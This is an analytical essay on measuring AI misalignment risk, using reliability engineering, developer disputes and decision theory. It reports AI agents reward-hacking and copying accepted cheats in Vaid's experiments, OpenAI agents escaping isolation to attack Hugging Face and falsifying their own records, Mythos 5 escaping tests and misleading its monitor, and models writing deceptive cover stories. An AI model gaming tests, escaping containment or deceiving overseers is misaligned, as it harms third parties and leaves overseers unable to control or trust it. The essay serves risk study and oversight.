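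That missing frequency matters as much as the percentages. If such a situation arises in one session in a million and a model does serious harm in 31 per cent of them, the overall rate is about 1 in 3 million sessions. If it arises in one session in 10,000, the rate is about 1 in 32,000. Reactor operators do not have this problem with a backup pump, because they know roughly how many times a year it will be needed.

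Bridge engineers could also use truck surveys from the 1970s for a code published in 1994, because steel and traffic had changed slowly. AI models change within months. In another of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment in 59 per cent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none. A failure rate measured on one model may therefore be badly out of date for the next.

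### Cheating that spreads

A reactor analyst who wrongly assumes that two pumps fail independently can underestimate the risk by a factor of ten or more. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independent inputs and that this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others too. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related.

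Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, directly measured one kind of dependence. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six commercial models, and fixed each experiment's design and predictions beforehand. Every agent received a programming problem with one wrong visible test, which correct code would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat on the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task honestly.

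Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated when theirs did not.

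Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34 per cent) still cheated.

If four agents each cheat 7 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all four will cheat about 1 time in 42,000. If each agent still has a 7 per cent chance of cheating on its own, but once one has cheated each of the others has a 94 per cent chance of copying it, all four will cheat about 1 time in 5. Testing each agent separately would give 7 per cent in both cases.

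Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters after three rounds was 12 per cent instead of 30 per cent.

The exceptions were a second problem in the same networks, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule, and Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than a model from OpenAI, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results show that this kind of failure can spread between agents,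 but not how often it does in commercial use.

OpenAI's agents had already failed together on a larger scale in the July incident that alarmed Amodei. They attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Between 8 and 13 July the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

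Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part, usually ones whose task was impossible because of an error in the test. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, which let the group get further than any of them could have alone. One agent handed out much of the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had assignments that traced back to it.

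Anyone compiling failure statistics would have to decide whether to count this as one failure or 700, just as analysts disagreed about whether Fukushima was one accident or three. Counting 700 independent failures would exaggerate how often agents fail on their own, while counting one would hide how far the failure spread.

A safeguard can fail along with the model it monitors. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor, itself an AI model, that reads a model's reasoning and actions. The monitor accepted Mythos 5's written claim that its surroundings were simulated, and flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. The same biased reasoning had caused both layers of protection to fail, which is a common-cause failure.

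### What 3,000 clean tests allow

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no misaligned behaviour. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 and the tests were independent, the probability of a clean record would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497, or just under 5 per cent.

The developer can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower rates. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean tests rule out rates above 3/*n*. A system that failed once in 1,000 tasks and handled a million tasks a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take about three million clean tests. Flight software has the same problem, but the formula's assumptions also fit AI tests poorly.

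One assumption is that test runs are independent. Anthropic's evaluation of biased reasoning ran each of 12 scenarios five times. If a test of that design found no failures and all 60 runs were independent, it would rule out failure rates above about 5 per cent. If a model always did the same thing in the same scenario, there would be only 12 independent results, and the test would rule out only rates above about 22 per cent. Real models fall somewhere between, but the incidents suggest that repeated runs can be closely related. Opus 4.7 went through the same exercise four times and mistook the same real company for its target every time.

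The tests must also resemble the conditions of use. Anthropic had tested its models extensively before release, but it had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. More runs of the existing tests would have narrowed the estimate only for the situations they covered. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly argue that when testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour and fail to bring out an ability, they have not shown that the model lacks it.

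An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, whereas a steel girder bends the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Of 3,000 clean tests, only 300 give evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, and 300 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 100. The developer would not know which 300 they were, or that the number was so small. If the model recognised every test, the results would give no information about its behaviour elsewhere.

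Tests might also exaggerate the danger. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning correctly described the surroundings as simulated. They might have behaved better if they had believed the situation was real. But Mythos 5 also described the real internet as a simulation while it was doing real damage, so a developer cannot simply discount bad behaviour in a test because the model recognised it as a test.

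### Incidents as failure data

One could reply that this picture is going out of date, because AI systems now fail often enough for engineers to learn from the failures. Amodei argues that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own, but that current models are a "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. METR regards OpenAI's decision to let outsiders investigate as an excellent precedent, and has urged AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. METR is now also investigating the four incidents at Anthropic.

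The work on biased reasoning shows how such data can help. Anthropic responded to the incidents much as bridge engineers responded to the Tacoma Narrows collapse. It had noticed the pattern beforehand but was not tracking it closely. Afterwards its researchers developed a measure of it and found that most older models averaged between 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, while the two newest averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. They also identified a kind of training that seems to help and added the scenarios to their standard pre-release tests.

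This is good evidence that incidents can add failure modes to the list and reveal some of their causes. Incidents are less useful for estimating rates, partly because the records are poor. Anthropic's first search missed an incident. At OpenAI, the investigators from METR and Redwood had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A small fraction of the activity was missing from their data. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified parts of their own record, though only on a small scale, whereas a cracked girder does not alter the readings of the gauge attached to it.

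The data also depends on what companies choose to publish. Platformer points out that nobody required OpenAI to release so much detail. A company that reports no incidents may have safer models than one that reports four, or it may have searched fewer transcripts than the 481 million OpenAI examined.

Even complete records would not show how the incidents people have seen could lead to the disasters they fear. Reactor analysts have event trees that connect a failed pump to a core melt. No agreed event tree connects a break-in during a test to a permanent loss of control, so two experts can accept every fact about the July attack and still draw very different conclusions about the larger risk.

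People may not even agree on what kind of failure occurred. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, after replays and other analyses, Anthropic had concluded that the same transcripts showed misalignment and that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Its researchers still sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

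## What AI developers dispute about misalignment

Most frontier developers agree that misalignment is a real risk, despite the public quarrel of September 2026. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI treat it as real, and even Meta, which opposes a coordinated slowdown, accepts that AI could endanger humanity. The two best-known people who dismiss the danger of a catastrophe, Jensen Huang and Yann LeCun, work elsewhere. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips on which much of the industry trains its models. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, used to be Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs AMI Labs. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, describes AMI Labs as building world models for industry, meaning AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings behave.

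The dispute combines four questions: whether misalignment occurs, whether it could become catastrophic, what causes it, and what would fix it. Huang and Dario Amodei nearly agree on the first and disagree most on the second.

### Whether misalignment occurs

Several companies have found misalignment in their own models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Meta and Anthropic have both reported models escaping from their sandboxes, which are sealed test environments. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. The actions included attempts to create fake identities online and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

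LeCun comes closest to denying that any of this is misalignment. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He is partly right, since OpenAI scored its agents on their tasks, and METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But nobody had asked them to attack another company. If misalignment includes using means that the developer did not intend, the attack was misaligned however poor the sandbox was. LeCun may mean something narrower by misalignment, such as a machine that forms its own goals.

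According to Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, Huang told the podcast host Ezra Klein that the Hugging Face incident exposed two engineering problems, one of containment and one of alignment.

### Whether it could become catastrophic

Huang told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. He had already called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense", without giving a date, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). LeCun told Forlini that he does not worry about extinction "at all". The table lists their figures alongside others from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which collects experts' estimates of "doom".

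| Who | Outcome | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | The world ends in 2030 | 0% |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "Doom", with no single definition | below 0.01% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science | Human extinction within ten years | over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI researcher | Human extinction | 10–20% |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Human extinction | up to 20% |
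| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom", with no single definition | 99.9% |

Yampolskiy's figure is about 10,000 times LeCun's maximum. NASA's managers and engineers differed by a factor of a thousand about the shuttle, but they were estimating the same event, whereas the AI figures cover different outcomes and periods. Huang's 0 per cent is for 2030 and Hinton's 10 per cent has no date, so a reader could accept both. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, takes roughly this position in Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, arguing that many risks from AI are real but extinction by 2030 is a fantasy. Published figures for the same person also vary. Axios reports that Musk goes as high as 20 per cent, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 10 to 30.

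Huang told Klein that Hinton's 10 per cent has no basis in science or research. He is right that nobody has calculated it from an agreed event tree with measured inputs. As Axios explains, people in AI labs may use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. But Huang's 0 per cent is no better derived, and taken literally it would mean that his own account of the technology could not be wrong. He probably didn't mean it that literally, since he told CBS in the same interview that concerns about AI safety are legitimate.

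Amodei fears that AI's capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He believes this became more urgent around the summer of 2026, when AI began to contribute heavily to building its successors. In his November essay, he argues that the size of the risk depends on how builders and governments behave, and he rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice". His 25 per cent is therefore partly a forecast of human conduct. A bridge's calculated failure probability also assumes that somebody will maintain the bridge, but engineers know much more about how well highway departments maintain bridges than forecasters know about how AI builders and governments will behave.

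Sam Altman has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, and Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports two reactions to Dario Amodei's September essay. Elon Musk reposted it with the words "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis wrote that its details needed work but its direction was correct.

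AI developers also disagree about how much harm to tolerate. In October, Altman said that the world might have to accept "some bad things happening", including major hacks and scams, because people would do far more good than harm with AI. Huang replied that he would accept no cybersecurity incidents at all (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*). Huang, who sees no chance of a catastrophe, therefore sets the stricter limit on small accidents. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement, just as better steel tests would not determine which reliability index a bridge authority should require.

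### What surveys of researchers measure

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, have repeatedly surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. Their latest survey dates from 2024, before any of the break-ins described above. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that 1,580 researchers took part, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Seventy-two per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

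Grace and colleagues had used the same phrase in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, 1,321 of whom received and answered this version of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. Half of these respondents therefore answered 5 per cent or less, and the other half must have averaged at least 27 per cent. Neither the median nor the mean alone describes the views of such a divided group.

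The 2024 median must have been at least 10 per cent, twice the 2023 figure. Some of the increase may come from differences in wording or in who replied. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in several ways. When they asked about the long-run effects of AI that could outperform humans at every task, 38 per cent of respondents gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 10 per cent chance.

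Survey results depend heavily on who answers. Researchers put a version of the 2023 question to the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University. Before the event began, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent, three times the AI researchers' mean. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, and the same could be true, to a smaller degree, of researchers who choose to fill in a survey about AI risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the response rate in 2023 as 15 per cent and describes efforts to reduce this kind of bias. It also reports that a larger survey by another team had a response rate of only 4 per cent.

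Critics also object to the survey's subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that a preoccupation with speculative catastrophes distracts from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. This argument is about priorities and could be correct even if the survey's estimates were accurate.

The surveys' main limitation for the dispute over misalignment is that the question covers AI causing a disaster by any route. A respondent who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, but expects the AI itself to do as it is told, might also answer 10 per cent. The surveys are good evidence that concern about catastrophe extends well beyond a few executives, but they give little evidence of what researchers think would cause it.

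### Two readings of one incident

Huang and Amodei both accept that OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Huang thinks the testers should have isolated the agents properly and told them which ways of reaching their objective were off limits. Nolan reports that Huang compares the isolation problem to the early consumer internet, when clicking on a website could infect a computer with a virus. Browser makers solved that problem by isolating each website from the rest of the machine, and Huang wants AI agents isolated in the same way. LeCun likewise calls the incidents "totally preventable" and thinks that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

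Amodei thinks the damage was small because the misaligned agents were not yet very capable, and he expects more capable ones soon. He also argues against treating the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wants every frontier developer to act as if its own agents had carried out the attack.

In a bridge engineer's terms, the sandbox's strength is the resistance, and the agents' ability to break out is the load. Huang believes competent engineers can keep the resistance above the load. Amodei worries that the load has begun to grow faster than anyone can strengthen the sandbox.

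The browser analogy partly supports Huang, since isolation did make ordinary browsing much safer. But a useful agent, unlike a website, needs access to its user's files, email and the like, and a sandbox cannot prevent misuse of access the agent is supposed to have. Huang's second remedy, a clear statement of what is off limits, has to address that misuse.

Poor instructions seem to explain some incidents but not others. A forceful prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays, but most of Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule against cheating after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

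Others in the industry emphasise how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and receives rewards for passing tests. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more capable models become better at reward hacking and may get round safety measures to do it. If this is the main cause, a better sandbox would contain the behaviour while training continued to produce it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, agrees that controlling a system more intelligent than all of humanity would be an immense challenge, but according to Huamani he thinks Anthropic makes the risks worse by treating its model Claude as if it were a person.

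These beliefs about causes lead to different remedies. Huang told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification and 20 per cent into design, whereas most AI labs put 80 per cent into making their models more capable. He expects the labs to reverse that balance and thinks the computing power they use for evaluation could grow tenfold. That shift makes sense if the labs already know how to check their models and have put too little effort into it. Chip designers can usually write down what a circuit should do and test whether it does.

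Amodei wants time as well as money because he thinks researchers still have to work out how to align more capable models. He estimates that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Fortune (2026) quoted Marks, a lab researcher, who similarly described current techniques as "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". If Marks is right, labs that spent ten times as much on evaluation would find more faults but might not know how to repair them.

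Both men want outsiders to check the labs' work. Huang has also called for engineers to trace real accidents to their root causes and for independent assessments modelled on financial audits, according to 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026), a Chinese account of his appearance at a September event. Anthropic and METR have both published investigations of the kind he describes.

### Evidence that could separate the readings

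Many results would fit both readings. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 often tried to leave its test environment, but its successor never did. Huang could cite this as proof that engineering works, and Amodei as proof that alignment research works when a company takes the time to do it.

A more useful test would set successive models against sandboxes built to a standard that both sides accept as competent. Suppose that testers run ten separate trials, in each of which a new model has a week to get out. Someone who shares Huang's view might expect an escape in 1 trial in 100, and someone who shares Amodei's might expect one in 3 trials out of 10. If the trials are independent, the chance of ten trials without an escape is

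0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 on the first view and 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028 on the second.

A result with no escapes would therefore be about 32 times as likely if the first view were correct, and an observer who had thought the two views equally plausible should then give the second only about a 3 per cent chance. Two escapes would be about 56 times as likely on the second view. A single escape would barely favour either view, since its probability is about 9 per cent on one and 12 per cent on the other. No result could change the mind of an observer who began by giving either view a chance of exactly 0 per cent.

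The figures of 1 in 100 and 3 in 10 are invented, and the two sides would have to supply their own before the trials began. The trials would also have to be repeated with each new generation of models, because Amodei's claim concerns a trend. If a sandbox contained one model, that would show only that its resistance exceeded the load from that model when it was tested.

In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months, which means between March and September 2027. Evaluators could check this prediction fairly soon by testing agents on a simulated network. If the most capable agents still failed such a test in late 2027, Amodei would have been wrong about the timing, though he could still be right that agents are moving toward that capability.

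Such tests work less well if models hide what they are doing. Mills's sources claim that the most advanced internal models have sometimes concealed their reasoning or written a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. A model that behaved well because it had recognised the test would show no misbehaviour, which would seem to support Huang. Evaluators would therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account, such as complete records of what it did on the network.

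### When a builder should stop

Huang has asked why anyone would want to advance a technology they expected to end civilisation, and told Fortune that people who believe this "really ought to stop working on it". LeCun has made the argument more harshly. According to The Decoder, he called Amodei "a doomer" who "keeps working on 'AGI'" (artificial general intelligence), and concluded that Amodei must be dishonest, corrupt or convinced of his own superiority.

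In November, Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Both he and Huang make the decision to build depend on what the builder believes. But Huang is addressing people who are sure of disaster, whereas Amodei puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 25 per cent and thinks careful builders can make it much smaller. He also thinks that if companies such as his stopped, authoritarian states might build the technology first.

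Huang, who sells chips to the labs, also has a rule for when they should be shut down, and it may be stricter than Amodei's. He told Klein that if the labs say they have no way to contain their experiments, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down". Amodei's rule applies only if safe AI turns out to be impossible, while Huang's could apply to a lab that had temporarily lost control of its experiments. According to Mills's sources, the newest internal models have been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests. If Huang believed those sources, his rule would seem to require shutting down the labs.

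Neither rule works unless the lab can tell when the condition has been met. Klein asked Huang what should happen if the labs themselves cannot judge whether their AI is safe, according to *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese report on the interview. Huang's advice not to ship a product that isn't ready is good for a lab that knows its product isn't ready, but it doesn't help a lab that can't tell, which is also the gap in premise 2 of Mark Zuckerberg's argument.

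If everyone who feared a catastrophe followed Huang's advice, the people who worried least would build AI. Some have already left. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". But worried people still work at the labs. Marks said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

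### Disagreement inside the companies

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees at both companies no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use. One researcher feared that models smarter than people could trick them, and that many current safety methods would then stop working.

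OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

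Anonymous sources may not be typical, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. A letter signed by more than 1,300 lab employees is stronger evidence that the concern is widespread. The signers argued that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Huang rejected this, telling Klein that nobody is forcing the labs to ship untested products.

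These disagreements make it harder to attribute a single view to a company. An official estimate at Anthropic or OpenAI might resemble NASA's 1 in 100,000, which the engineers closest to the hardware thought too low. At Anthropic, though, the chief executive is also worried, and some of his staff disagree with him mainly about whether to stop.

### Commercial motives

Each side accuses the other of commercial motives. Huang told CBS that executives who warn of the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and that they want relief from existing laws. He appears to have meant antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, and product liability law. When Hubinger wrote in September that AI could kill everyone, some commentators saw it as marketing by fear, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. LeCun had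 already said in May that AI executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Fortune, 2026). By October he was calling their warnings about extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

Huang and LeCun have financial interests of their own. Huang's company, Nvidia, is the most valuable in the world because AI developers buy so many of its chips, and a slowdown could reduce its sales. Nolan notes that Huang's enthusiasm for open models, which anyone can download and run, also suits Nvidia, since anyone who runs them still needs hardware. LeCun runs an AI company that Alexander says is worth about $3 billion.

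Alexander gives three reasons to doubt that the warnings are a commercial trick. He writes that they would be an "incredibly dumb" plot, that researchers with no stake in the companies are about as worried as those inside them, and that the executives were worried before they had companies to promote. He cites a record of a debate from October 2013 in which Amodei, who did not work in technology at the time, discussed the danger of superintelligence with other people concerned about it. This is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, but he could still be wrong, and a sincere belief can also be convenient for the person who holds it.

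A financial interest is a reason to check someone's evidence, and outsiders can check some of the evidence here better than the rest. Investigators from METR and Redwood examined the Hugging Face attack, so readers don't have to rely on accounts of it from OpenAI, Huang or Amodei. Nobody outside the companies has published a comparable investigation of the unreleased models that worry Mills's sources.

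## How beliefs about risk change what a safety-minded builder does

Suppose that an AI company can release a new model today or spend a few months on safety work first. The delay would cost the company 10, in whatever unit it keeps its accounts, and would halve the chance, p, of a disaster that would cost it 1,000. On average the work saves half of p times 1,000, or 500p, so the delay pays if

500p > 10, which means p > 2 per cent.

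A builder who puts p at 0.1 per cent expects the delay to save 0.5 and releases the model, while one who puts it at 10 per cent expects the delay to save 50 and waits. They value safety equally, since both would lose 1,000 in a disaster and both do the same calculation. Their risk estimates differ by a factor of 100, while those of NASA's managers and engineers differed by a factor of 1,000.

If the true probability of disaster is 5 per cent, the builder who released the model should have waited, because the delay would have reduced the expected loss from disaster by 25 while causing a loss of 10. But there is still a 95 per cent chance that no disaster follows, and the builder may well take the months without one as proof of good judgment.

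Larger damages in court would have little effect on this builder's decision. If the loss from a disaster doubled to 2,000, the break-even value of p would fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and a builder who put p at 0.1 per cent would still release. The loss would have to exceed 20,000 before waiting looked worthwhile.

Builders also have to judge how much the delay would achieve. If the safety work removed only a twentieth of the risk instead of half, the delay would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 20 per cent, so the builder who puts it at 10 per cent would release too. Someone could share Amodei's fears completely and still see no point in waiting if they think nobody yet knows how to use the time.

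Mark Zuckerberg's argument that each lab can be left to build safely requires only that every builder's estimate of p be on the correct side of the break-even point. A builder who puts p at 3 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent will both wait, so their estimates don't have to match.

### When different beliefs lead to the same delay

Some safety work would be profitable even if no disaster were possible. If the same few months also made the product reliable enough to add 12 in sales, a builder who put p at zero would also wait. Zuckerberg has cases like this in mind when he says there is "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right", as The Express Tribune reported. His best example is Meta's assistant, Muse.

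Meta's AI agent Muse can send emails, book travel and even sell a car for its user, so it needs access to the user's accounts. Paul, covering the launch for Reuters on 8 September 2026, writes that Meta delayed the release in April to make the product more secure. The finished version includes a second agent that watches what Muse plans to do and in some cases makes it ask for permission. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, said the extra work let the company "hit the minimum bar we needed to".

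The wait does not seem to have hurt Meta. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, reports that Muse rose quickly to the top of Apple's App Store and that OpenAI responded with a rival product, Dots, before the end of September. This is evidence that a company can act on a safety concern without waiting for its competitors.

However, Meta alone set the minimum bar, and its employees were still finding faults in the week of the launch. One asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and the agent bypassed its guardrails and exposed the employee's private iCloud photos. Another asked it to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, and found that it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes.

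Customers notice and resent these faults. A builder would want to fix them whether it thought extinction impossible or quite likely, because unreliable agents don't sell. The Muse delay is therefore poor evidence of how Meta would treat a danger that its customers could not see. A builder's motive to address that kind of danger has to come entirely from its estimate of p.

### The most optimistic builder decides

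When each member of a group can take a step alone, the person who most overestimates its value is the most likely to take it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) illustrate this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* with the story of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier. In 1859 he had a dozen or two rabbits brought from Europe so that he could hunt them. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

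Imagine five builders considering a project that is in fact unsafe. Each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, and any of them can go ahead without the others. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one proceeds is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

If 20 builders each judge correctly nine times out of ten, and their errors are independent, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them is wrong. The group is therefore much more likely to produce a mistake than any single builder, whose chance of error is 10 per cent.

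In a model by Bostrom and colleagues, each agent estimates a project's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly about 16 per cent of the time, and four agents produce at least one wrong action about half the time. The higher rate comes from letting the highest of several estimates decide, not from bias or selfishness, since the errors are as likely to be too low as too high and all the agents want what is best for everyone. A similar effect occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the prize is worth.

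The same arithmetic applies when everyone has to take part. If a joint slowdown works only when all five builders join, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of seeing the need for it, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one refuses and the slowdown fails. Bostrom and colleagues retell a Norse myth in which the god Baldr could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and a single giantess kept him there by refusing.

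A builder who knows about the curse can allow for it by asking, "If I turn out to be the only one who wants to go ahead, what does that imply about my estimate?" Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious this should make a rational agent. On a scale where project values and estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1, an agent acting alone should proceed if its estimate is above zero. With two agents, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can manage such calculations, and suggest that the group could vote instead. If the five builders above accepted a majority decision, the unsafe project would go ahead only if at least three of them made the mistake, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time.

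AI companies fit the assumption of independent errors only loosely, because they read the same research and hire each other's staff. If all five builders always made the same mistakes, the chance of an unsafe release would drop from 41 per cent to 10 per cent. But whenever they were wrong, all five would release, so a vote among them would not catch the error, just as a vote among the suspension bridge designers of the 1930s would not have saved the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

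Differences of opinion in the industry also last longer than random errors. Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei each bring much the same view of the danger to every new model. If one builder is consistently the least worried, it will go ahead first every time, and the others' delays may do little more than change who releases first.

The curse can also help when a project is actually safe. If each of five nervous builders has only an even chance of recognising that it is safe, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a later reply, emphasises a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly support them. Much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably have lost a vote among his colleagues on whether to leak the Pentagon Papers. Bostrom and colleagues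 answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse partly offset that hostility.

For AI, the answer depends on how bad the worst mistakes are. A maverick's failed invention usually costs much less than a successful one brings in, so a society can tolerate many failures. If one mistaken release could do permanent damage on the scale Amodei fears, later successes could not make up for it. Builders who doubt such damage is possible will see less reason to give up the freedom to act alone, so the disagreement about p is also a disagreement about whether the curse matters.

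### Shared beliefs and other people's losses

Now let every builder believe that p is 10 per cent, and let them all be right. The disaster still costs 1,000 in total, but the builder who causes it bears only 100. The other 900 is external harm, meaning damage that falls on people other than the builder who took the risk. The delay now saves the builder

0.5 × 0.10 × 100 = 5,

which is less than its cost of 10, so all the builders release. The delay would have saved everyone else 45. Nobody in this example misjudges the danger or disagrees about it. With only a tenth of the loss to bear, a builder finds a delay worthwhile only if p is above 20 per cent.

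Courts can close the gap by making the builder pay for more of the harm. With p at 10 per cent, waiting is worthwhile for the builder only if it expects to bear more than 200 of the 1,000. Dina reported that Huang reminded Klein that companies that ship unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability. But damages, unlike the threat of prison, are limited by what a company owns, so they deter least when the possible harm is greatest.

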